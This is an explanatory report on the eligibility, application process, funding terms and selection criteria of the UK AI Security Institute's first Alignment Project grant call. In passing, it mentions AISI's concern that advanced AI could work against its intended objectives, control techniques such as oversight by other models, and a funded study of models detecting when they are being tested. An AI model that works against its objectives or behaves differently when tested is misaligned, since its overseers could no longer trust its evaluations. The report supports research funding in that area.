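# The Alignment Project's first call: eligibility, application and selection

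## What the call offered and when it ran

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads it and funds it together with a coalition of governments, companies, investors and philanthropies. The first call for applications opened on 30 July 2025, closed on 10 September 2025 and drew more than 800 applications. The UK government announced on 20 February 2026 that 60 projects had won grants.

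AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a UK government ministry. It studies what advanced AI systems can do and develops ways to reduce the risks, and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making such systems safe, secure and beneficial. Its *Grants* page listed earlier funding, including a Systemic Safety programme, which supported 20 projects on society's resilience to AI, and a Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 a project for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse. The Alignment Project's usual maximum grant was five times the Challenge Fund's, and its subject matter was much narrower.

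The Alignment Project covered AI control as well as AI alignment, so a proposal could address control alone. Alignment is research on building AI systems that do what people intend and do not attempt harmful actions. Control is research on preventing harm from an AI system even if it attempts harmful actions. The examples of control techniques in AISI's launch post, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, are restricting a system's capabilities and using other models to oversee it. AISI's research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, opens with a question about each field.

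### Why AISI brought in partners

The UK government announced the fund in a press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In it, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and argued that progress was too slow to keep up with AI development. This concern rested on a forecast on the fund's website, where AISI judged that current methods for training and controlling AI would probably not be enough for future systems. AISI cited early signs from small-scale experiments that advanced AI could work against its intended objectives.

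Outside partners brought more money, as well as resources that a government grant scheme does not usually have readily available, chiefly cloud computing and investors willing to back start-ups. The government presented growing the field as a shared international responsibility and invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join after the launch.

Nine partners stood beside AISI on the first day:

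- two Canadian bodies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR);
- two UK public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency;
- two companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the AI developer Anthropic;
- Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, from philanthropy and venture investment.

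AISI left CIFAR out of the list in its guidance for applicants. This looks like a mistake, since CIFAR was already advertising the call on 5 August, when *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described it for Canadian readers. The coalition also had an advisory board of seven experts, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

### The offer

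AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* put the fund's total at £15 million ("over £15 million" in the press release). Projects would typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, though partners might consider more. The total would fund 15 projects at £1 million each or 300 at £50,000 each. AISI set no target number of projects, and told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the number would depend on the scope and cost of the proposals it received.

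The government promised computing as well as cash, including up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits. This was the only contribution from a single partner for which it gave a figure at launch, and it did not make clear whether the credits counted towards the £15 million. Transformer's news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Anthropic as a second source of computing, which fits AISI's later remark that it had a budget "with AWS and other providers". Applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if security or safety required it and the request was proportionate to the project.

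The other two parts of the offer were support from AISI's network of alignment researchers and domain specialists and, for companies, possible venture investment in return for equity. In one passage of the guidance, AISI told applicants that as recipients they "will receive" funding, computing and venture capital, but in another it listed what a package "may include" without mentioning venture capital. The second passage is the better guide because AISI also wrote that it would decide each package case by case.

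AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general, though neither range was a strict limit. A participant in the August webinar assumed a different range, 4 to 18 months, and AISI's published answer did not correct it.

AISI would pay recipients monthly in arrears, once they had reported on agreed milestones. It would consider a single payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. These terms mattered for small organisations without reserves, which would have to cover salaries before the first payment arrived.

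### The planned timetable

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest (EOI), and those shortlisted then wrote a full application. AISI planned to make final decisions within 16 weeks of launch.

| Step | Planned date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and opening | 30 July 2025 | – |
| Information webinar | 11 August | 12 days |
| Last day for questions | 13 August | 2 days |
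| EOI deadline | 10 September | 28 days |
| First-stage results | 17 September | 7 days |
| Full applications due | 15 October | 28 days |
| Funding decisions | 5 to 19 November | 21 to 35 days |

The official documents differ slightly on dates and times. AISI gave 17 September for the first-stage results in its guidance and 18 September in its question-and-answer document. In the guidance, it allowed shortlisted applicants four weeks to develop their proposals, but in the answers it described this as typically taking three. The EOI deadline also varied, though the difference would have affected only someone submitting in the last hour. AISI set it at 11:59pm GMT, which in September is 12:59am the next day in British time. *The Alignment Project*, an entry in the UK government's online list of grants, gave a closing time of midnight.

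Questions closed four weeks before the deadline, so a researcher who heard of the call in late August could read AISI's answers but could not ask new questions. AISI gave itself one week to sift the first stage, whereas it had allowed two to four weeks for the Challenge Fund. With more than 800 applications, that meant sifting well over 100 a day, though AISI could not have known the number when it fixed the date.

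AISI expected successful applicants to sign the funding agreement within two weeks of receiving it and to hold a kick-off meeting within about two weeks of signing. On that schedule, the first projects would have started before the end of 2025. Several people at the webinar objected that nobody can recruit a researcher that fast. AISI replied that it preferred a quick start but had set no fixed start date. It said applicants could include hiring time in their plans, and it would try to accommodate a later start, such as March 2026, if the application asked for one.

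### What happened after the deadline

The awards became public 93 days after the last planned decision date. The UK government announced them in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release for the closing day of the AI Impact Summit in India. (The web page carries the date 19 February 2026, but the text refers to "today" as Friday 20 February.)

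Funders often tell winners privately, settle the paperwork and hold the public announcement for a suitable occasion such as a summit, so those 93 days do not measure how late AISI was in telling applicants. Two other pieces of evidence narrow down how late it was.

Irving (2025) appealed for money on Bluesky on 27 November, eight days after the decision window closed. Irving and AISI's alignment team had by then reviewed the applications and found about 100 of them very promising, and the fund was short by £13 million to £17 million. AISI was therefore still looking for about as much money as the original fund when, under the published plan, every applicant should have had an answer. It seems unlikely to have settled the full list of 60 by then, though it may still have told the strongest applicants on time and kept others waiting while it raised more.

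On 10 February 2026, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced that DSIT had granted funding to three of its principal investigators, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute, 2026). The grant would support five full-time researchers for two years to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. Ten days later, the government described the first grants as awarded "today", which cannot be literally true of every project.

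The institute did not give the date it heard or the date work would begin. This one grantee was therefore notified at most 83 days after 19 November, and possibly much sooner. AISI published no notification or start dates in its account of the awards. A delay of some weeks seems likely for at least part of the field, but its length is unknown, which makes it hard to compare with Irving's appeal.

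### From £15 million to £27 million

AISI's appeal for money largely worked. In a blog post on the awards, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reported £12 million in additional funding, bringing the total to £27 million. Six partners had joined: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money. Neither AISI nor the government said how much each of the other partners gave.

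The new £12 million was £1 million below the bottom of the range Irving had named in November. The fund supported 60 of about 100 promising projects. AISI did not explain why, but a shortage of money may be part of the reason.

In its February blog post, AISI described the £27 million as the total funding available for alignment research, which could include money held for later rounds. It later wrote on the fund's homepage, *The Alignment Project*, that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round, to "over 60 projects". If the homepage is right and the total covers 60 grants, the average grant is about £450,000, well within the advertised range.

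The homepage doesn't explain "over 60". AISI may have made a few more awards after February, or someone may have shortened the earlier wording without much thought. Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include Irving and two other members of AISI's alignment team, uses a third figure, the "£30m Alignment Project", perhaps as a round number. It is safest to treat £27 million as the size of the fund after February 2026. It is certainly not the amount researchers had received by then, because the fund paid in arrears.

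### The second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government promised a second round for that summer. AISI still expected applications to reopen then when it updated its research agenda in the spring. By 13 August, however, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to a notice on the homepage, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. The notice directed researchers to AISI's grants page for news.

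AISI gave no reason there. One possible reason is that it lost people who had run the first round. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau are all listed in Resolution's founding team, and more AISI researchers were to follow them. But Resolution's announcement does not connect the move with the second round, and AISI was still advertising a post in its alignment team in October 2026. Another possible reason is money. If the first round used up the whole £27 million, a second would have needed a new appeal to the coalition.

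In its August notice, AISI left open the possibility of a similar call in 2027 or later. If AISI meant the notice's word "academic" strictly, that call would be narrower than the 2025 call, which was open to non-profit organisations and companies as well as universities. AISI named no programme, budget or opening date. Prospective applicants should check the grants page, because the 2025 rules may not carry over.

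## Who could apply

AISI opened the call to researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country. Each application had a named lead applicant who took responsibility for it. Most of the conditions concerned the lead applicant's host organisation, because the host would sign the funding agreement and receive the money.

### The eligibility statement

Applicants had to complete an eligibility statement before they could start the EOI. In the statement, AISI asked the lead applicant to confirm four things:

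1. The organisation named in the application was an academic institution, a relevant non-profit or a relevant for-profit.
2. The lead applicant had the authority to begin the application on the organisation's behalf.
3. The lead applicant would give AISI and its funding partners all the information they needed for due diligence.
4. AISI and its partners could process the data in the form under the General Data Protection Regulation.

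AISI defined an academic institution as one eligible for funding from its own country's research funding agency, such as the Research Councils in the UK or the National Science Foundation in the United States. In the EU, the institution had to be eligible for European Research Council funding. A relevant non-profit was a legal entity that operated for a collective, public or social benefit and was registered as such in its own country, for example with the Charity Commission in the UK or as a 501(c)(3) organisation in the United States. A relevant for-profit was "primarily a commercial entity".

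AISI did not explain what made a non-profit or a company "relevant". In its question-and-answer document, it also listed "research bodies" among the eligible hosts but did not define them. A research institute outside a university would presumably have had to qualify as an academic institution or a non-profit.

Despite the confirmation about authority, AISI told webinar participants that they could submit an EOI before they had all the approvals they needed. It encouraged them to contact their research office and finance department early.

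### Countries, partners and repeat applications

Researchers could be of any nationality and based anywhere, subject to due diligence and anti-money-laundering checks. Hosts outside the UK gave their own country's registration number, and AISI encouraged them to add a DUNS number, an international business identifier, to speed up the checks.

Consortia could apply as long as the lead applicant's host was eligible. Collaborators could work for other organisations or as individual consultants. AISI and its partners would sign an agreement only with the host and pay only the host. The host had to make its own arrangements with collaborators and bear the risk of choosing them.

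University spin-offs, companies that grow out of university research, were also eligible. AISI did not say which of its three categories they belonged to, but most are commercial, so the company terms would normally have applied.

A host could submit any number of applications if each was distinct. A researcher could also submit several distinct EOIs, but anyone who succeeded with more than one would have to show they could run the projects at the same time. Teams of one or two people could apply, and AISI had no preference for larger ones. AISI also encouraged unsuccessful applicants to its Systemic Safety programme and Challenge Fund to apply.

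### The employment rule and independent researchers

Lead applicants faced a stricter rule. They had to be affiliated with an eligible organisation, and AISI defined affiliation as an employment contract with the host for the duration of the funding. On that wording, an honorary title or student registration was not enough. If a researcher moved to another university during the project, the funding agreement would end.

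Most PhD students could not lead a project, because the host institution had to employ the lead and universities typically do not employ PhD students. They could be collaborators, and students employed by the host could lead. That exception would have helped more students in countries such as the Netherlands and Norway, where universities commonly employ doctoral researchers, than in the UK. AISI could still shortlist a proposal that had an ineligible student as lead, and would then tell the team during the second stage to name an employed member as lead instead.

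AISI published the employment rule on launch day, in a document with no question about independent researchers. When participants raised the subject at the August webinar, AISI wrote that independent researchers with a good idea could apply and that it might match them, case by case, with a host to administer the grant. In reply to a question about people willing to leave company jobs for research, it wrote that independent researchers would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation".

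The two positions are compatible if the contract only had to exist once the grant began. AISI required employment "over the duration of the funding", which need not include the day of application. A researcher with no employer in September could have found a host through AISI, signed a contract and met the rule in time. But AISI said the matching was for "grant administration purposes", which suggests that the host would just handle the money and the researcher would remain independent. In that case, AISI would have been waiving its own employment rule. AISI did not say which arrangement it meant.

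The eligibility statement required an eligible organisation at the start, but AISI did not explain what an applicant without one should enter, who would look for a host, or what would happen to a good proposal if no host came forward. AISI published these answers on 13 August, the last day for questions, so an independent researcher who read them had at most a few hours to ask for details.

### The route for companies

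Companies could apply because some members of the coalition were willing to fund them. Universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, while a company might instead receive venture capital in exchange for a share of its ownership. AISI said it would give details later, including when investors would make their offers.

Companies also had to accept additional terms that depended on the funding partners' requirements, and AISI warned of possible extra due diligence for them. It gave few specifics, but said that publishing work from venture-backed projects might raise questions about commercial or sensitive information, and told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results.

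The fund's backers could provide start-ups with anything from $100,000 to $1–2 million, according to *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a post on GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for the LessWrong forum. ("Interp" is interpretability, research into the inner workings of AI models.) The $100,000 would be "pre-seed" money, the earliest investment a start-up usually raises. At the exchange rates of the time, the range was roughly £75,000 to £1.5 million, so the largest investments would have exceeded the fund's usual maximum of £1 million. Start-ups had the same deadline as other applicants.

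These figures are less reliable than AISI's own. The post refers to AISI as "they" and counts Google DeepMind among the collaborators, although AISI did not list it as a partner.

It is unclear whether a company could ask for a grant instead of investment. In one answer, AISI wrote that for-profits "may receive" venture capital and not-for-profits "receive grant funding", which suggests that only not-for-profits could get grants. But AISI also limited the public subsidies that a commercial applicant could already have received, which would have had little purpose if no company could receive a public grant.

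### The £315,000 subsidy limit

In UK law, a subsidy is support from a public authority that gives an enterprise an advantage it could not have obtained on commercial terms. The authority normally has to assess a subsidy against a set of principles, including its effect on competition. The *Subsidy Control Act 2022* lets an authority skip most of the rules for small sums, known as Minimal Financial Assistance (MFA), if the recipient's total over up to three years is no more than £315,000.

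The limit applies only to enterprises. Section 7 of the Act, in *Part 1 Overview and key interpretation*, defines an enterprise as a person or group that offers goods or services on a market, but only "to the extent that" it does so. The test therefore depends on activity, not legal form. A charity that charges for training courses can be an enterprise in that part of its work, according to *Subsidy Control*, the government's guide for recipients.

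Scientific research at a non-profit organisation, by contrast, is often not an economic activity, as the Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Guidance for the United Kingdom Subsidy Control Regime* (2025) explains. A research organisation that uses only a small share of its capacity for commercial work, for example less than 20%, may not be an enterprise. AISI was therefore right to tell academic institutions and non-profits that the limit generally did not apply to them.

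AISI was less careful in describing how the limit worked:

| | AISI's wording | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money that counts | "Grant funding" under the Act in one answer, "MFA grants" in another | MFA in cash or in kind, plus a few similar types of small subsidy |
| Period | The last three fiscal years | The current financial year so far and the two before it |
| The new award | No mention | Counts towards the limit |
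| Recipient | The applicant organisation | The whole group, if the organisation belongs to one under common control |

The most important omission from AISI's wording is the new award. A company passed if it had received no more than £315,000 in the past. The Act requires the company to confirm in writing that the new award will not take it over the limit, and the authority cannot make the award without that confirmation.

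The financial year ends on 31 March. An authority "gives" a subsidy when it makes a binding commitment, usually by signing the agreement. For a grant agreement signed in November 2025, the period began on 1 April 2023. If signing was delayed until after 31 March 2026, the period began on 1 April 2024, and awards given before that date no longer counted.

Even a company with no earlier subsidies could receive at most £315,000 as MFA, less than a third of the fund's usual maximum. A larger public grant was still legally possible. The Department for Business and Trade's *Subsidy Control rules* explains that authorities do not have to use the exemption. They can instead assess a subsidy under the full rules or, if it meets the conditions, use a ready-made scheme for research, development and innovation. AISI wrote only that an enterprise over the limit "may be ineligible" and did not say whether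 it would consider these alternatives.

A subsidy has to come from public resources, so a private investor's own money would not normally count towards the limit. Public investment on terms that a commercial investor would accept is not a subsidy either.

### Due diligence

AISI checked every applicant's legal registration and financial viability. It also used Spotlight, which the government's *Grants management function* page describes as an automated due-diligence tool that highlights risks to inform grant decisions.

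AISI referred applicants to the Department for Transport's *Spotlight privacy information notice* for an explanation of Spotlight. That department uses the tool to look for signs of fraud, bribery and corruption. It compares an applicant's details with records from Companies House, the Charity Commission and, if necessary, the credit agency Experian. The data include bankruptcies, disqualified directorships and directors' convictions. Companies House and the Charity Commission are UK registers, so AISI probably needed other evidence for many foreign hosts.

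An application would not proceed if the checks pointed to financial instability, a risk of fraud or a failure to meet the eligibility criteria. AISI and its partners could also remove an application if they were not satisfied with the applicant's information. AISI gave no threshold for financial viability, so young organisations had little way to tell whether they would pass.

### Four cases

Professors at US universities could apply most easily. The university qualified if it could receive National Science Foundation funding, and the professor met the employment rule for lead applicants if their contract covered the whole grant period. Nationality did not matter. The subsidy limit was unlikely to matter, since fundamental research at a university is not normally an economic activity. The professor could submit the expression of interest before the university had finished its approvals.

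A PhD student without an employment contract needed someone else, most obviously a supervisor, to lead. The student could still do much of the research as a collaborator, and the grant could pay for the student's work on the project, though not for a full four-year PhD. AISI did not say whether such a student could apply as an independent researcher. If not, it was odd that a student at an eligible university could not lead when AISI would help a person with no university find a host.

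Unaffiliated researchers could apply, and AISI said it might find them a host, but it did not guarantee a match or a particular form of employment. It was safer to find an eligible employer before the deadline or join another team as a collaborator. AISI also warned that applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to be approved, which could count against career changers.

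A UK company that had already received £200,000 of MFA met the limit as AISI worded it, because £200,000 is below £315,000. Under the Act, it had only £115,000 left, assuming that all of the earlier money fell within the period and that no other company in its group had received any. It could take a £100,000 grant as MFA, but not all of a £300,000 one. The Department for Business and Trade's guidance allows a company to take part of an award as MFA, up to the limit. For a £300,000 grant, that would mean £115,000 as MFA and £185,000 under the full subsidy rules, if AISI was willing to apply them. Otherwise the company would have to ask for less or seek the rest from a private investor in exchange for equity.

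## What applicants submitted at each stage

Once applicants had completed the eligibility statement, they could fill in the rest of the first-stage form, the EOI, on DSIT's online funding portal. The form's three main answers could total at most 1,200 words.

### The expression of interest

AISI listed every field in its guidance, so applicants could draft their answers before they opened the form.

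| Field | What the applicant entered | What assessors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Lead applicant's name, role and email address | Who was responsible for the application |
| Organisation | Name, country, regulator and registration number | Whether the host existed and could receive money |
| Career history | Link to an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile | The lead applicant's experience |
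| Collaborators | Names, roles and affiliations | Whether the team had the skills it needed |
| Research outputs | Up to five, with links | Whether the team had done relevant work before |
| Project title | One or two sentences | The subject |
| Problem statement | Up to 500 words | Importance, method and novelty |
| Research Priorities area | The area the proposal mostly concerned | Where it fitted in AISI's agenda |
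| Deliverables and timeline | Up to 500 words | Whether the plan was realistic |
| Budget narrative | Up to 200 words | Whether the cost suited the work |
| Additional information | Anything else relevant | Special circumstances |

The organisation's details were mainly for due diligence. Applicants also chose an entity type, such as "Limited Company", which AISI told webinar participants to use to show whether they were applying as a company or a non-profit. The entity type didn't reliably distinguish the two, because many UK charities are limited companies and AISI told universities to choose "limited or non-limited company" according to their registration. Assessors would have needed the other details to tell a charity from a start-up.

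The lead applicant and all collaborators could list at most five outputs between them, so a large consortium could list no more than one person applying alone. Patents and products counted as well as publications and preprints, which helped engineers and start-ups with few papers.

AISI suggested that applicants use the problem statement to explain what the problem was, why it mattered to the Research Priorities, how they would solve it and what was new about the work. Dividing the space evenly among these four points would leave about 125 words for the method, which had no field of its own. AISI encouraged proposals that addressed several priorities, but applicants still had to pick the main one.

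The deliverables could be papers, code, simulations, experiments, services, prototypes or a mixture. AISI also asked applicants to mention any ethics approval they needed and any reason for a late start. Neither had its own field, so both belonged in the timeline or under additional information.

For the budget narrative, AISI asked for a rough estimate and an explanation of why the organisation needed the money. A rough estimate was enough because assessors only had to judge whether the cost was in proportion to the work, and shortlisted applicants could revise it later. An exact budget would have meant calculating overheads with the host's finance staff, and about seven in eight applicants would have done that work for nothing. AISI also told applicants that asking for more money would not hurt their chances if they justified it.

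AISI was not quite consistent about how rough the cost estimate could be. In one answer it wrote that it did not expect accuracy, but in another it asked for "as much certainty and detail as possible". A total with a few main cost headings would have satisfied both requests.

### Revision with a Research Sponsor

AISI invited 101 applicants to the second stage and assigned each a Research Sponsor based on the subject of their proposal. The sponsor contacted the applicant first, and they agreed how often to meet over the next three to four weeks. Applicants with concerns about their sponsor could write to the fund's mailbox.

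According to AISI, the sponsor could help with:

- **scope**, by clarifying what the project would cover and what it aimed to achieve;
- **method**, by commenting on the research design and whether it was feasible;
- **risks**, by pointing out what might go wrong;
- **costs**, by matching the budget to what the research needed.

The sponsor also made a final check before the applicant submitted. In its later account, AISI mentioned work on each project's "theory of change", the steps by which the research was supposed to lead to safer AI. This would have especially helped mathematicians or economists new to the field, who might have had a strong technical idea without knowing how an AI developer could use it.

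During these weeks, applicants and sponsors also agreed how often the project would report and how international teams would share data across borders.

### The full application

The second-stage submission had three parts. In the eligibility declaration, applicants confirmed that nothing affecting their eligibility had changed since the EOI, or gave updated details. In the full research proposal, they developed the ideas in their EOI, using a template in the funding portal. In the budget, they broke down and justified their expected costs.

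In its question-and-answer document, AISI described the same package as an updated EOI, a project plan, and the required resources and costs. Applicants were therefore expanding their first-stage text after receiving the sponsor's comments.

### What the grant would pay for

The fund covered 100% of eligible costs. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* divided these into five categories:

1. **Personnel:** salaries, employer taxes and pension contributions for people working directly on the project, including contractors. The host had to keep records of their time.
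2. **Materials and minor equipment:** items used mainly for the project, less any resale value at the end.
3. **Licences and access:** software, datasets and cloud computing.
4. **Travel and subsistence:** project trips with receipts, but not ordinary commuting.
5. **Overheads:** the host's indirect costs, such as rent, administration and shared IT.

Hosts could claim no overheads, claim a flat 20% of labour costs, or calculate their own figure. The flat rate needed no further documents and let AISI process a successful application much faster. AISI would review a calculated figure before accepting it. Collaborating organisations could not claim overheads.

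Applicants had to give all sums in pounds, and those outside the UK converted at the Bank of England's exchange rate on the day they submitted. If the pound then fell by 5% against the dollar, a US host would receive 5% fewer dollars than planned. It could not budget a contingency fund to cover the shortfall because AISI excluded contingency costs.

AISI also excluded long-term capital spending, staff training, lobbying, gifts, tax the host could reclaim and the cost of setting up a new organisation. Independent researchers who wanted to found a non-profit to receive the grant would therefore have had to pay for legal advice and registration themselves.

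AISI allowed equipment in the cost guidance, but DSIT's standard grant agreement excluded buying assets, defined to include equipment, unless the grant was explicitly for capital use. A host that needed its own server would have been wise to get that written into the agreement.

### A six-month budget

Take a university team that needs two or three researchers for six months:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
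| Staff | £120,000 |
| Software and computing | £20,000 |
| Travel | £5,000 |
| Overheads (20% of staff costs) | £24,000 |
| **Total** | **£169,000** |

The 20% flat rate applies only to staff costs, so computing and travel don't increase the overheads the university can claim under it. If the university's real overheads were £60,000, the flat rate would leave £36,000 uncovered, and the university would have good reason to claim a calculated figure instead, despite the slower review. Cloud credits from the fund could reduce the £20,000 for software and computing.

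Under DSIT's agreement, the host had to pay each month's costs before claiming them. It had until the tenth working day of the next month to submit the claim, and DSIT would pay within 30 days of approving it. If the team spent its £169,000 evenly, it would spend about £28,167 a month. If the host claimed on the last permitted day, and DSIT approved the claim that day and paid 30 days later, the first payment would arrive around the middle of month 3.

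| End of month | Costs paid so far | Grant received so far | Covered by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £28,167 | £0 | £28,167 |
| 2 | £56,333 | £0 | £56,333 |
| 3 | £84,500 | £28,167 | £56,333 |
| 4 | £112,667 | £56,333 | £56,333 |
| 5 | £140,833 | £84,500 | £56,333 |
| 6 | £169,000 | £112,667 | £56,333 |
| 7 | £169,000 | £140,833 | £28,167 |
| 8 | £169,000 | £169,000 | £0 |

(Figures are rounded to the nearest pound.)

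The host has to cover a third of the grant from its own funds for most of the project. DSIT set no deadline for approving a claim. If approval took three weeks, the host would have paid out £84,500, half the grant, by the end of month 3 without receiving anything.

A large university could absorb this easily, but a small non-profit might need a loan. A host needed DSIT's written consent before borrowing money in connection with the grant. Loan interest does not fit any of the five cost categories, so the host would probably have had to pay that too. The advance payment that AISI offered in exceptional circumstances was most valuable to such organisations.

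### How long projects could last

AISI changed its advice on project length while the call was open. In the first version of its answers, published on launch day, it recommended four to six months for every project and said it would consider longer ones case by case. Two weeks later, it recommended that range only for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general.

Applicants had to propose a timeline before they knew which coalition member might fund the work. Other documents were more consistent with the shorter range. AISI wrote the cost guidance for projects of four to six months, and DSIT's example agreement schedules six monthly payments.

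The shorter range does not seem to have been a strict limit, since DSIT funded the ELLIS Institute's two-year project. One award cannot show how AISI treated the rest, but it suggests that a well-justified long project could get government money.

### The objection about recruitment

In its original guidance, AISI planned a kick-off meeting within two weeks of the host signing the funding agreement. It later changed this to "ideally within 2 weeks", though elsewhere in the revised guidance it still expected the project itself to start within that time. The government's grant listing kept the original wording.

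When webinar participants objected that this left no time to recruit, AISI also assured them that it would not reject a strong proposal solely because the team still had to hire. It had no preference between paying for existing staff and new postdoctoral researchers.

AISI's suggestion to include recruitment in the timeline only partly addressed the objection. If hiring took three months of a six-month project, only three months would remain for research. A longer project or a later start was a better solution.

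The standard agreement was more flexible than the two-week target. DSIT could treat a project as in default if work had not begun within three months of the start of the funding period. A host whose funding period started in March 2026 would have had until June before it risked default, although the delay would still have used up funded time.

### The funding agreement

AISI first told applicants that the agreement was "not negotiable" and then that it was "typically not negotiable". The change probably reflects the number of funders. A commenter on *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* quoted the fund's application page as saying that the agreement for projects funded by DSIT and AISI was standard and not negotiable. DSIT warned that other coalition members might use different terms.

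DSIT published an example of its agreement. The example still contains a drafter's comment and several references to a nonexistent "paragraph 0", so the signed versions probably differed in some details. The main terms were as follows.

**Reporting.** Hosts had to report to DSIT every month on agreed performance measures. AISI also expected monthly calls with the Research Sponsor, though it said requirements would vary with the project's length and value. When the project ended, hosts submitted a final report on their findings and deliverables. They also had to provide independently audited evidence of how they had spent the grant and keep their financial records for seven years.

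The host owned what it produced. DSIT received a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use the material to support other projects, and could pass that right to others. The licence was non-exclusive, so the host could still use or sell its own work. But it also let DSIT reproduce and sell products based on the material, which a start-up would have wanted to consider carefully.

AISI said it would decide on any publication restrictions case by case. DSIT's agreement has no general requirement for the department to approve research papers. Under the agreement, the cost of publishing results is eligible, and the host must acknowledge DSIT's support.

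**Other funding.** Hosts could combine the grant with money from elsewhere, but they had to tell DSIT before accepting it. DSIT could refuse permission.

DSIT awarded the grant on the basis that the funded activities were non-commercial research. A company could perhaps have met this condition with a separate research project, but the standard agreement did not suit companies that wanted public money to develop a product.

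DSIT could change the project's scope or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice. Either side could end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). DSIT accepted no liability for the cost of ending staff contracts. A university that hired a researcher for two years therefore took on a longer commitment than DSIT did.

If a host could not finish its project, the fund would review the case. It could stop the funding or ask for part of the money back unless the host had a valid reason.

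### Comparison with the Challenge Fund

AISI had used much the same procedure for its Challenge Fund a few months earlier. Applicants to the fund also submitted an eligibility statement and EOI, then worked with a Research Sponsor on a full application. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, and AISI accepted applications only from academic institutions and non-profits. The fund totalled £5 million, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*.

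AISI planned roughly 8 to 10 weeks from EOI to decision in both funds but divided the time differently. Challenge Fund applicants typically had two weeks with their sponsor, while Alignment Project applicants had three or four. To allow for this, AISI scheduled less time to sift the Alignment Project EOIs.

Some of the Alignment Project's rules came from complaints about the earlier Challenge Fund, which originally paid researchers only when they finished their projects. Three months after the fund launched, AISI announced in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it would pay monthly in arrears to ease the strain on smaller organisations. It also published cost guidance because applicants had found budgeting confusing. Under the original rule, the host in the example above would have had to cover the full £169,000 until the project ended.

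## How projects were assessed and who chose them

AISI's researchers reviewed the EOIs and drew up the shortlist, and other reviewers then assessed the full applications. AISI judged proposals on five criteria. The first was relevance to the fund's objectives, which AISI set out in detail in its Research Priorities.

### The Research Priorities

AISI built the agenda around two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten our collective security (control), and how to design systems that do not attempt them (alignment). A project had to address one of the two to be in scope. Control had its own part of the agenda, and AISI arranged the alignment problems by discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists ten, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental:

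- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
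- methods for post-training and elicitation, which adjust a model after its main training and draw out what it can do

AISI welcomed any project that tackled one of the two questions, even if the problem was not on the agenda. It pointed applicants to other lists of open problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment. Policy and governance studies could qualify if they fitted the priorities and met the criteria, and work on computer security or data privacy could qualify if it had a link to AI safety.

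AISI admitted that the agenda covered some areas in much more detail than others, mostly because AISI's own teams or their collaborators had worked on them. For example, AISI noted in The Alignment Project post on the forum LessWrong that many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Debate is one method for doing so, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

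AISI asked readers not to treat the extra detail on some research areas as a sign of importance, but it still gave some applicants an advantage. A researcher working on debate could tie a 500-word problem statement to a specific question that AISI had already explained, while someone in a field AISI covered only briefly had to use some of those words to show why the problem mattered.

AISI deliberately emphasised some areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. One outside reader found the resulting list "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in a short forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, citing information theory, game theory and cognitive science. This is only one person's impression, but the list supports it, since the first five of its ten disciplines are largely mathematical. Two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, also praised the fund's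 search for "provable guarantees" in endorsements published by AISI.

### The five criteria

AISI described what it wanted under each criterion in its guidance for applicants.

| Criterion | What a proposal needed |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem within the fund's objectives, and an explanation of how the work would advance the Research Priorities, fill a gap in knowledge or help policymakers and practitioners |
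| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, a realistic timeline and budget, and a plan for risks |
| Innovation | New methods or perspectives that went beyond small improvements to existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs, a route for getting the findings to people who could use them, and attention to what industry or regulators needed |
| Capacity to deliver | A team with the right expertise and track record, clear roles and a justified budget |

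An application had to meet all five criteria to succeed, according to AISI's question-and-answer document. But when a webinar participant asked which criteria mattered most for shortlisting, AISI replied that it evaluated EOIs "holistically".

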